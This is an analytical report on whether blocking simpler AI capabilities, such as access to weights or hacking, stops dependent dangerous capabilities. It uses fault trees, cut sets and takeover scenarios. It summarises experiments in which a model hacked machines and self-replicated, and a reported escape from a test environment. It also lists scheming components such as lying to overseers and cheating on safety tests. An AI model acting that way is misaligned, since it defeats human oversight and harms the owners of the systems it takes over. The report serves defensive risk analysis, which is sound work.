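# Whether blocking simpler AI capabilities also blocks the more dangerous ones that depend on them

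## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the recent work looks at particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a biological weapon, or building better AI. Some of these abilities seem to depend on others. For instance, an AI system that spreads copies of itself across the internet needs computers to run them on, and one way to get computers is to hack into other people's. This suggests that people could defend against an ability nobody yet knows how to stop directly by blocking a simpler ability it depends on.

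The claim is that if capability B needs capability A, then blocking A also blocks B. If C needs B, then blocking A also blocks C, even if nobody has studied C. This inference is valid (philosophers call the rule modus tollens), so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue either that B doesn't need A or that the defence doesn't block A.

A thief who wants to drive off in a parked car needs some way to start the engine. The key is one way, but on many older cars the thief can instead join the right wires under the steering column. An immobiliser prevents this by keeping the engine off unless it detects the right key. The thief could still take the car with a tow truck, which doesn't require starting the car's engine.

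The AI counterpart is self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without its developer. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, which do nothing until a powerful machine runs them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. With one prompt and no further help, a model had to find a flaw in a web application on another machine, steal login details, copy a set of weights and the software around them, and start the copy running. Some models never succeeded, while the best one succeeded in a large majority of attempts. It copied another model's weights because its own were out of reach on its developer's servers. In one run, the original model took over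 a second machine, and successive copies took over a third and a fourth before the researchers stopped the experiment. The researchers had given every target one easy flaw and no defences, so the success rates are not a forecast for real networks. But on any network, a model would have to break into a machine before it could copy itself there.

Self-proliferation requires computers, and hacking is only one way to get them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that earns money, for example through online piecework, and uses it to rent cloud computers. In earlier replication experiments, the researchers gave the model access to a second machine.

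### Capabilities, prerequisites and routes

A capability is something an AI system can do when it has suitable tools and prompting, even if it never does it. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its definition how competently a system performs a task "in specific conditions", so a test result applies to the conditions of the test. Researchers separate capability from propensity, a system's tendency to use what it can do. The claim about blocking concerns capability. If it holds, it applies equally to a criminal who misuses a model and to a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since both need the same capabilities to succeed.

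A higher-tier capability is one that depends on another, lower-tier capability. These labels make sense only within a given chain. Hacking, for example, is higher-tier relative to writing code but lower-tier relative to self-proliferation on stolen computers.

A prerequisite is a capability or resource that a system must have to acquire or use a given higher-tier capability. Developers already use the word. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling autonomy "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition", where self-exfiltration means a model smuggling out its own weights. A precursor is a capability that usually appears before another one, whether or not the later one needs it, so blocking a precursor may not block the later capability.

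The definition of a prerequisite covers both acquiring a capability and using it, and the difference can affect when a defence works. A pianist may have needed a teacher to learn but needs a piano to play, so removing the teacher after ten years of lessons changes very little, while removing the piano stops the playing at any time. Similarly, a defence aimed at how a model learns a capability must be in place before the model learns it, but defenders can block what the model needs to use that capability later.

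Many prerequisites are not abilities. Carter Musheno illustrates this with ladders and gates in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. AI can add rungs by, for instance, explaining how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. A novice and a state weapons programme start with very different ladders, so a model that is harmless when one actor uses it can give another the last rung it needs.

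A route is a set of capabilities and resources that together suffice for a higher-tier capability or outcome. Self-proliferation has at least three routes. The model could hack a machine and copy the weights to it, rent a machine and copy them there, or find a person who provides one. As Shevlane and colleagues point out, users can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks, and other people or AI systems can be hired to do part of the work. A test showing that the model lacks a capability therefore doesn't by itself show that the route is blocked. To block every route, a defender has to remove at least one element from each, and engineers call such a combination of elements a cut set.

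### Three ways to block a capability

A defensive mitigation is any measure that removes a capability from a model, denies access to it, or makes its use fail in the real world. These three kinds of measure fail in different ways, though people often call them all "safeguards".

Removal changes the model itself. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it by adjusting the weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledges the limits of these methods. A user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the prompt. Further training on a small dataset may restore what a developer has unlearned. A model may also piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material, such as general chemistry combined with unrelated optimisation techniques.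 Removal can also hinder legitimate research, because the biology that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines.

Denying access leaves the capability in the model's weights but makes it harder for people to use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter prompts and answers, check who their customers are, and release powerful models to a few users first. They can also restrict what the model itself can reach or do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities that its surroundings offer, from its permissions, the authority it has to use them. A model with excellent hacking skills but no network connection has the capability to hack but lacks the affordance. All these measures depend on the developer keeping control of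 the model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that small teams who hold a model's weights can remove many safeguards cheaply, that clever prompts get around others, and that thieves may take the weights.

Hardening the world means changing the things that an attacker would act upon. Software companies repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Firms that make DNA to order can screen the sequences that customers ask for. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, and they define it as reducing the harm from AI while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". They illustrate it with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff:

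- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company keeps staff names and contact details private, so the criminal has nobody to write to.
- Defence makes the attempt fail. The emails arrive, but trained staff don't fall for them, or one person's login is not enough to open the sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after the attempt has succeeded, for example because the company had planted misleading documents among the real ones.

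The claim about chains requires stopping the lower-tier step from working, and only avoidance and defence do that. Once the criminal is inside the system, that step has worked, and whatever depended on it becomes possible. Remedies can still be well worth having, but they don't break the chain at that link.

The Frontier Model Forum's five categories fit this division fairly well. Capability limitation is removal. Behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, and access control all deny access in some way. "Supporting ecosystem" measures, in which developers share information and tools with governments and other organisations, help others harden the world.

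Hardening a target doesn't change what the model can do. Suppose a hospital repairs the flaw that an AI system could have used to enter its network. The repair doesn't change the system's weights, and the system will get the same score as before on a standard set of vulnerable test machines. It will also still be able to enter the network of a second hospital that hasn't made the repair. The first hospital has removed only the opportunity to use the flaw on its own machines.

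This is a weakness for the second hospital, but it is also the main advantage of hardening. A repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model is used to look for it, including stolen models and models built without safeguards. The repair also leaves the ability available to people with good uses for it. How much hardening protects in practice is less certain. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well such measures work against AI, and took many of their examples from older risks.

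"Blocked" therefore has two meanings in this debate. Removing a prerequisite from a model may prevent it from ever gaining the higher-tier capability. Hardening outside systems may leave the model with both capabilities, so that it could still copy itself in a laboratory but not onto those systems. The two approaches could protect people equally well, as long as the hardening covers every system that matters.

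### Ability and power

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler extended this idea by asking what would happen if the AI were superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "cognitive superpowers", including hacking. Bostrom counts an agent as having a superpower only if its capabilities in some area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same superpower at the same time.

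Drexler thought readers would confuse a superpower with sheer ability, so he introduced the term "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. A supercapability is a property of the system itself and comes with superintelligence. A superpower also requires that nobody else has anything comparable, which may or may not be the case. As a rough parallel, a modern chess program will beat any human alive but has no advantage over an opponent running the same program.

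A few pages later, in a section on whether superintelligent agents with hostile or alien goals would necessarily threaten the world's stability, Drexler made the claim that matters most for blocking: "In a prepared world, mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers." To prepare, defenders would use very advanced AI to invent attacks and design answers to them, in simulations tilted in the attacker's favour. They would put well-resourced security systems in place before any hostile agent appeared, watch for dangerous physical capabilities, and act to stop them. He pointed to operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees as an early sign that strong defence is possible.

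This is a claim about what defenders could achieve under favourable conditions, and Drexler himself described it as an abstract sketch. The conditions are demanding, because defenders need to have the advanced AI first, time to prepare without opposition, and a political order willing to accept the surveillance and enforcement. Drexler raised the political problem but did not try to solve it. His distinction is still valid even if the world never makes these preparations. It explains how a defence can succeed without making any AI system less capable. It also shows why such a defence has to keep improving, since power in this sense is relative and a barrier that stops one generation of models may not stop the next.

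### The usual list of dangerous capabilities

Applying the claim requires names for the capabilities in the chain. Later work mostly takes these names from the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023.

| Capability | What a model with this capability can do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Make people believe false things and keep the story consistent |
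| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor can gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
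| Situational awareness | Tell training, testing and real use apart, and know facts about itself |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its surroundings, obtain money and computing power, and run many other AI systems |

The list doesn't rank the nine capabilities or show which depend on which, although the paper says the most dangerous cases will probably combine several and calls for research into the combinations. Some dependence is still visible. The description of self-proliferation, for example, includes exploiting a vulnerability, which is a form of cyber-offense. The paper also leaves out generally useful skills such as understanding text and browsing the internet. Nearly every capability on the list depends on those skills, but no developer could remove them and still have a product, so a defender has to look for prerequisites that are more specialized than these skills but simpler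 than the listed capabilities.

As of late 2026, several of these capabilities are no longer hypothetical. In July, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking task, measured in expert working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since improved faster than that, and one has completed all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Results in biology are more mixed. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering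 a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the physical work. In AI research, scores on tests of engineering skill have risen quickly, but it is harder to tell how much real research has sped up as a result.

In hacking, models already have the lower-tier capability that defenders would want to block, while in biology some of the prerequisites are still missing from every model. Whether blocking can work in either field depends on what the higher-tier capability requires, how many routes lead to it, and how early and completely defenders can close those routes.

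## When blocking one prerequisite blocks everything above it

A capability needs only one working route, and a route works only if all of its parts are available. Computer scientists draw these relationships as an AND/OR graph, in which an AND gate joins the parts of a route and an OR gate joins the alternative routes.

To run a copy of itself outside its developer's control, a model needs both access to its own weights and a machine powerful enough to run them, so these two requirements meet at an AND gate. The model could get the machine by hacking into one or renting one, so hacking and renting meet at an OR gate.

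Blocking one prerequisite is enough when a capability requires all of them (an AND gate), but when any one of them would do (an OR gate), they must all be blocked. For example, to run a copy of itself, a model needs both its weights and a machine. If the developer keeps the weights out of its reach, the copy can't run, however good the model is at hacking and however much money it has. Making other machines impossible to hack isn't enough, because the model can still rent one.

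The same rule applies further up. Suppose an AI system could carry out a plan only by running thousands of copies of itself. Keeping the weights out of reach would then block the plan too, even if the defender knew nothing else about it. But if the plan could also work with a single copy on the developer's own servers, copying would be only one input to an OR gate, and blocking it would not block the plan.

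So blocking a prerequisite blocks everything above it only if, for each capability above it, every route runs through that prerequisite.

### Cut sets and fault trees

A cut set is a set of prerequisites whose removal blocks every known route. It is minimal if the defender can't leave out any member. The copying example has two minimal cut sets. One contains only access to the weights, and the other contains hacking and renting. Blocking both access to the weights and hacking would also work, but that set isn't minimal because blocking access to the weights is enough. Ideally, there is a minimal cut set with just one member, since the defender then only has to block one prerequisite.

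Reliability engineers have used similar diagrams, called fault trees, since the 1960s to work out how complicated machines could fail. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, explains how to build one. The analyst starts with a single undesired event, the "top event", and asks what could immediately cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, until the causes are basic enough to stop. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is plugged or no water is reaching it. The real cause may be a burst pipe in the street, but an analyst who jumped straight to that explanation could miss a closed valve between the street and the tap.

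Early in the Apollo programme, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back was so low that NASA largely gave up this kind of calculation until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The calculation was probably too pessimistic, since six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did land, and all seven came home. The nuclear industry took up these methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the US nuclear regulator's guide to them.

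The engineers' vocabulary can cause confusion. In a fault tree, a "minimal cut set" is a smallest combination of events that causes the disaster, which for AI capabilities would be a route. Stamatelatos and colleagues use "minimal path set" or "minimal prevention set" for a smallest set of events whose prevention rules out the disaster, which corresponds to a cut set for AI capabilities. The terms are reversed because engineers want to prevent the failures that would stop a rocket from working, while defenders want to cause the capability losses that would stop an attack.

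Engineers get much of a fault tree's value before they assign any probabilities. If one event can cause the disaster by itself, they try to fix that first. They also look for combinations of similar parts, such as several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once.

Engineers can also use numbers to rank the events, for example by how much the probability of disaster would fall if a given event never happened. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly. A similar pattern in AI capabilities would help defenders, but that figure comes from machines that people designed and whose parts they could list.

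### A worked example

To run a copy of itself, the model needs access to its own weights and either a machine it can hack or one it can rent. Suppose that each of these three is available with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others.

Since both routes need *q*, the model needs *q* and at least one of *p* and *r*. The chance that *p* and *r* are both missing is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of having at least one is 0.75. This gives:

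P(*T*) = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

Adding the probabilities of the two routes, 0.25 each, gives 0.5, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which all three parts are available. Those cases have a probability of 0.125, and subtracting it gives 0.375 again. Engineers often just add the routes anyway, because the probabilities they work with are usually so small that the overlap hardly matters.

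If the defender blocks *q*, P(*T*) falls to 0. Blocking *p* instead leaves the route through *q* and *r*, which has a probability of 0.25. Blocking *q* therefore lowers P(*T*) three times as much as blocking *p*, even though all three parts were equally likely to be available.

There could also be a separate route that doesn't use *q*. For example, someone may have already stolen the weights and be willing to run them. If this route works with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, the chance that every route fails is 0.625 × 0.9 = 0.5625, so P(*T*) is now 0.4375. Blocking *q* reduces P(*T*) to 0.1.

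| What the defender blocks | P(*T*) with the two original routes | P(*T*) with the separate route added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| *p* | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| *q* | 0 | 0.1 |
| *p* and *r* | 0 | 0.1 |
| The separate route | – | 0.375 |
| *q* and the separate route | – | 0 |

Blocking *q* still removes about 77% of the risk, which could be well worth the effort. But it no longer blocks everything above it.

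Closing the separate route alone lowers the probability by only 0.0625, because the model would often have succeeded through another route. Once the defender has blocked *q*, closing the separate route as well lowers it by 0.1, to zero. A defender who judges each measure by itself can therefore undervalue measures that work best together.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI, since a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. If *p*, *q* and *r* always appeared together, P(*T*) for the two original routes would be 0.5 instead of 0.375. Blocking *q* would still bring it to 0, because that result depends only on the shape of the graph. The 0.1 is less reliable, because attackers who find the other routes closed will probably put more effort into the one that's left.

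### Four takeover scenarios

In January 2026, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards an AI takeover. PauseAI campaigns for a temporary pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and the Observatory tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. The two groups started from the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, described four ways an AI takeover could happen, and matched each scenario to the capabilities it requires.

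In an AND/OR graph, each scenario is an AND gate with its capabilities as inputs. The four scenarios feed into an OR gate, since any one of them would be enough for a takeover.

| Takeover scenario | Capabilities on the site's front page |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and three more |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense, self-proliferation and two more |
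| Self-improvement | AI development |
| Collusion between AIs in powerful positions | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness, political strategy |

TakeOverBench's explanation of its approach describes the capabilities on these lists as "required to execute" the scenarios. Its pages for individual scenarios, such as *AI takes over by self-improving*, add that once AIs have the listed capabilities, "takeover scenarios like this one become possible". Blocking relies on the capabilities being required. If a capability only makes a takeover easier, the scenario may still be possible without it.

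Removing any single capability would not block all four scenarios, because no capability appears in all four lists. Self-improvement requires only AI development, which collusion doesn't require.

Blocking two capabilities is enough to stop all four scenarios, however. One has to be AI development, since nothing else stops the self-improvement scenario. The other three scenarios all require both long-horizon planning and situational awareness, so AI development together with either of these is a minimal cut set. The extra capabilities in the two longer lists don't change this result, because a blocked scenario stays blocked when more requirements are added.

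Blocking cyber-offense is less effective. It would stop two of the four scenarios, weapons and persuasion, which is a lot for one measure, but it would leave self-improvement and collusion open. The AIs in the collusion scenario don't need to break in anywhere, because people have already put them in powerful positions. Blocking AI development as well would stop self-improvement but not collusion. To stop collusion too, the defender has to block planning, situational awareness or political strategy, and blocking either of the first two would make it unnecessary to block cyber-offense. Cyber-offense can therefore belong to a minimal cut set for all four scenarios only alongside AI development and political strategy.

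#### Whether anyone could make the cut

The two-member cut sets are simple in theory but hard to put into practice. A software company can repair the flaw that a hacker would use, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order, but no comparable outside fix would stop a model from planning. Defenders can make a particular plan fail by blocking one of its steps, but that relies on a defence against some other capability, such as hacking.

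That leaves removing the ability to plan or denying people access to it, but planning is a large part of what customers pay for. TakeOverBench measures this ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 12%, or about five hours, on a scale where 100% means 40 hours. METR has found that time horizons are growing rapidly, and developers are competing to raise them further, so developers are unlikely to agree to a limit.

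Situational awareness is a little easier to limit. Developers could withhold some facts from a model, such as where its servers are and who can administer them. But a capable model can often tell from the task whether it is being tested or in real use.

The graph also treats each capability as either present or absent, while real capabilities come in degrees. In their launch post, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledge that nobody knows exactly where the dangerous levels lie, or always how to measure them. For example, a planning score of 100% meant 8 hours at launch. A commenter who appeared to work at METR objected that METR's working figure was 40 hours, and described that figure as an initial guess at a warning threshold. The site switched to 40 hours within about a week, which cut every model's planning score to a fifth of its previous value.

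#### Missing routes and missing requirements

TakeOverBench describes each scenario as "one of the many possible ways" a takeover might happen, so blocking all four wouldn't rule out a takeover. Fault trees have the same limit. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a tree covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic.

Gradual disempowerment is a route outside TakeOverBench's four scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes scenarios in which people lose influence over the economy, politics and other parts of society step by step, as AI systems become better than human experts in many connected fields. This wouldn't require an AI to hack anything or conspire with other AIs. People might hand over one decision after another because the AI makes better decisions. Blocking AI development and situational awareness would stop all four TakeOverBench scenarios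 but might leave this route open. Blocking planning might do more, since it's hard to see how an AI could run a company or a ministry without planning ahead.

It may not be possible to draw such a scenario as a tree. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates risks that follow a direct path from those involving feedback loops and chain reactions. Chin recommends traditional risk-management techniques for the direct risks and methods that study the whole system for the others. In complex, tightly connected systems, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to be working properly. If many different combinations of small failures could produce the same collapse, there may be no single part common to all of them.

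Lists can also leave out requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists five things that AI systems aren't yet good enough at for people to lose control of them: planning far ahead on their own, concealing what they do, getting around oversight, reaching systems in the real world and preventing people from switching them off. TakeOverBench's list for collusion includes planning but none of the other four. If colluding AIs would also have to evade oversight, good enough monitoring could block that scenario, but someone using only TakeOverBench's list would miss that option.

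Leaving out a requirement hides a way to block the scenario, so the defender's position looks worse than it is. Leaving out a route makes the position look better than it is, because a seemingly complete cut set leaves a route open. The second mistake is more dangerous, since a defender who makes it may stop looking for other routes.

### Comparing interventions on a fault tree

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) built a fault tree to show where different safety measures would act. The tree's top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. In the scenario they consider, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself or design better successors. These improvements, which they call a takeoff, continue until an AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

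Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains its decisive advantage.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six prerequisites, so preventing any one of them would prevent this catastrophe. In practice, people can't choose whether self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, and it would be reckless to count on the AI correcting its own goals. Barrett and Baum also cite Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. People could still try to intervene in the creation of the seed AI, containment and the AI's goals.

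Barrett and Baum then attach five interventions to the lower branches. Review boards could stop risky projects, and funders could support safety research. Technologies such as brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI. Developers could confine an AI, for example by allowing it only to answer questions. They could also use some AIs to stop others from taking over.

Review boards would have difficulty preventing a seed AI because there are several ways to create one. Developers could copy a whole human brain in software, imitate parts of one, build a system with general human-level intelligence, or build one that is good at little except AI research. The tree also has branches labelled "other", for designs that nobody has described yet. An OR gate joins all these branches, so the boards would have to block every one. They might be able to stop a large, dedicated project, but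 not an AI that emerged from networks already in use. They could also miss projects that are secret or in other countries.

Copying a whole brain is the easiest of these routes to block. Someone has to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a digital description, and run the simulation. Blocking any one step would block the route, though a developer could still choose another design.

The tree also shows what each measure leaves open. Enhancing human abilities might help during a slow takeoff, but a fast one would by definition outpace even enhanced people. Confinement and AI policing make it harder for a superintelligence to escape, but neither helps if a developer never uses containment. Review boards could require containment but couldn't make it strong enough to hold, so it makes sense to use boards and confinement together.

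Safety research acts on more points in the tree than anything else. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches to giving an AI safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI while it improves, and any other method. For each approach they list five ways to fail, including a flaw in the theory, a coding error and interference by an adversary. Any one of these is enough to defeat the approach, and each could happen before or during takeoff, so there are thirty places where research could help.

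Barrett and Baum didn't know which gate to use for some parts of the tree. For example, they list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, openness to further training, and anything else. If any one of these is enough to keep the AI safe, failure requires all four to fail, so the gate should be AND. If the AI needs all four, a single failure is enough, so the gate should be OR. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?".

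Suppose each of four measures fails half the time, independently of the others. With an AND gate, the whole set fails only if every measure fails, which happens about 6% of the time. With an OR gate, a single failure is enough, so the set fails about 94% of the time. Better estimates for the individual measures would help very little until someone worked out which gate is right.

It's also easy to confuse the gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as an AI taking off "and" nobody containing it. If each barrier independently fails half the time, the "or" version gives a 75% chance of failure and the "and" version 25%. The "and" version fits their scenario better, since a contained superintelligence hasn't gained a decisive advantage.

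Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in the tree because they considered the values too uncertain. The tree can therefore show where each measure acts and what it leaves open, but not which measure would reduce the risk most. In a companion piece, *Risk analysis and risk management* (2017), they describe the eventual aim as finding the options that reduce the risk most for the money spent, which would require numbers that nobody had.

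### Six conditions for breaking a chain

Whether blocking a prerequisite will really block what depends on it comes down to six conditions.

1. **Every route passes through the prerequisite.** To check this, the defender imagines that the prerequisite has gone and looks for any remaining way to reach the higher-tier capability. The search has to include routes in which a person does the missing part, as well as combinations of AI systems. Attackers have often found ways around a block that its designers overlooked.

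2. **The block covers every holder.** If ten developers have a capable model and nine of them block a capability, anyone who can use the tenth model still has it. In the graph, the ten models are alternatives at an OR gate. For hardening, the alternatives are the targets. An AI looking for computers to run on doesn't care whose they are, so securing most of them may only send it to the rest. An attacker who wants the records of one particular hospital has far fewer alternatives.

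3. **The block comes in time.** It has to be in place before anyone has all the parts of a route. Defenders need to know roughly when the higher-tier capability will arrive and how long their own measure takes to set up. A repair that takes two years to reach every machine has to start two years early.

4. **The higher-tier capability needs the prerequisite for use, and not only for acquisition.** As with the pianist's teacher, taking away something that a model needs only for learning achieves little once the model has learned.

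5. **The higher-tier capability can't restore the prerequisite.** An AI that is good at AI development might rebuild an ability that its developers had removed. An AI that has already spread to many computers might use them to find new ways into others. The graph then has a loop in it, and analysts have to cut such loops before they can evaluate an ordinary fault tree.

6. **Blocking the prerequisite doesn't cost too much legitimate use.** A block on all programming would stop a great deal of hacking, but no developer would accept it. If a block is expensive, some developers will leave it out or weaken it, and then it no longer covers every holder.

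The fifth condition matters because real blocks are imperfect. If a block were complete and came in time, the AI would never gain the higher-tier capability and so couldn't use it to restore anything. In the worked example, however, the separate route still succeeds with probability 0.1 after the defender has blocked *q*. If reaching *T* let the AI regain *q*, success by that route would also reopen the way to every other capability that the defender had hoped to stop by blocking *q*.

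Keeping a model's weights out of its own reach meets these conditions fairly well. A model can't copy itself without its weights, and few customers need a model that can read them, although a model that helps its developer with AI research might have to handle weights. The block has to come early, because a copy running elsewhere already has its weights and can copy them again. Coverage is the weakest point, because the block can't apply to openly published models, whose weights anyone can download. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the AI couldn't reach its own weights and copied another model's instead.

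## Whether AI capabilities depend on one another in a known order

Copying a model certainly requires its weights. Many of the links that defenders would like to break are less certain because they connect one skill to another, and often the only evidence for them is that the first skill appeared before the second.

The first skill may then usually appear before the second without being necessary for it, in which case blocking the first would not prevent the second.

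Suppose every AI model so far has learned skill A before skill B. B may need A, A may just be easier to learn, or something else, such as more computing power, may produce both. The order alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out whether B needs A, researchers have to remove A and check whether B still appears.

### Breaking a dangerous capability into smaller ones

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) proposed breaking each dangerous capability into the smaller ones it depends on. They call these "precursory capabilities" but define them as "but for" skills, without which an action is impossible, which makes them prerequisites in this report's terms. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

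Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to know how to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and good hand-eye coordination. Those in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

The example also shows that true "but for" skills are hard to find. A thief who can't pick a lock could use explosives or threaten the bank manager. Pistillo and Stix write that a thief with locksmithing skills is "more effective" than one without, which is a much weaker claim than saying the theft requires those skills. Perceiving the vault comes closer to a real requirement, but stopping people from seeing isn't a feasible way to prevent burglary.

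Their AI example is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the AI's developers didn't intend. They arrange its components by how close they are to the danger:

- At the far end, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals.
- Next, it can reason that others exist who can affect it, and then that they oversee it and have different goals.
- Closer in, it can work out that it is less likely to succeed if anyone discovers its goals.
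- Closer still, it can lie about its abilities and its goals, at first under ordinary oversight and later under strong oversight.
- Finally, it can cheat on safety tests without anyone noticing.

Some of these links are convincing. A system can't see a reason to undermine its overseers unless it can first reason that others can affect it. This is almost true by definition, so it needs no experiment. But a useful assistant also needs the components furthest from scheming, and the nearest ones are so close to scheming that they would be about as hard to block as scheming itself. Pistillo and Stix offered the list only as an illustration and expected others to refine it.

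AI companies had already published partial lists of their own. Pistillo and Stix report that Anthropic named eight simpler tasks as steps toward dangerous autonomy, and OpenAI named seven. Both lists include self-replication, acquiring resources and coping with shutdown attempts. Only Anthropic's includes deceiving people, and only OpenAI's includes self-improvement.

#### What developers would do with the list

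Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as they found one, before releasing the model. A month later, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposed a standard list of precursory capabilities to replace the capability levels at which several companies have voluntarily committed to take extra precautions. Those levels are often vague. OpenAI's policy, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Under Pistillo's proposal, a company that found a listed capability in a model would have to take protective measures, and would pause development or release if it couldn't make a well-supported argument that the model was safe.

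Neither paper proposes removing a precursor capability so that the dangerous one never develops. Defenders could use the same list of precursors that way, but they would need to be surer that the dangerous capability depends on them. A precursor that appears first only nine times out of ten can still give a good warning, but removing it might not stop the dangerous capability from developing.

Pistillo also considered the objection that such a list isn't feasible because researchers understand capabilities poorly, new ones appear quickly, and an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He replied that companies could start with whatever they already agree on, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the formal standard until later. That seems reasonable for a warning system, but a list can go out of date quickly. In one of his own examples, OpenAI's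 policy of December 2023 didn't cover scheming, which had become a concern with the company's newer models by the time he wrote.

### When the early sign gives no warning

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were more sceptical. Their paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out the assumptions behind the companies' testing plans. Under those plans, a developer decides which capabilities should come before a dangerous one, tests for these precursors, and stops if a model shows any. This could go wrong in three ways.

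A simpler capability may not be necessary for the dangerous one it is expected to precede, so a model could become dangerous without ever showing the simpler one. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some capabilities appear in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they found no good method for establishing in general that one capability must come before another.

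The precursor and the dangerous capability may also appear at the same time. This could happen if a third factor produces both, or if a small increase in scale takes a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them.

Finally, a dangerous capability may appear between two tests. If a developer tests a model every three months and the dangerous capability follows its precursor by two months, the precursor could appear just after one test and the model would have both by the next. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that the companies' plans rely on a "safety buffer" between the precursor and the dangerous capability, whose size nobody can predict.

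Tests can also miss a precursor capability that a model already has. In hacking tests that Barnett and Thiergart describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. So if one capability seems to appear before another, that may be because testers learned to elicit it first.

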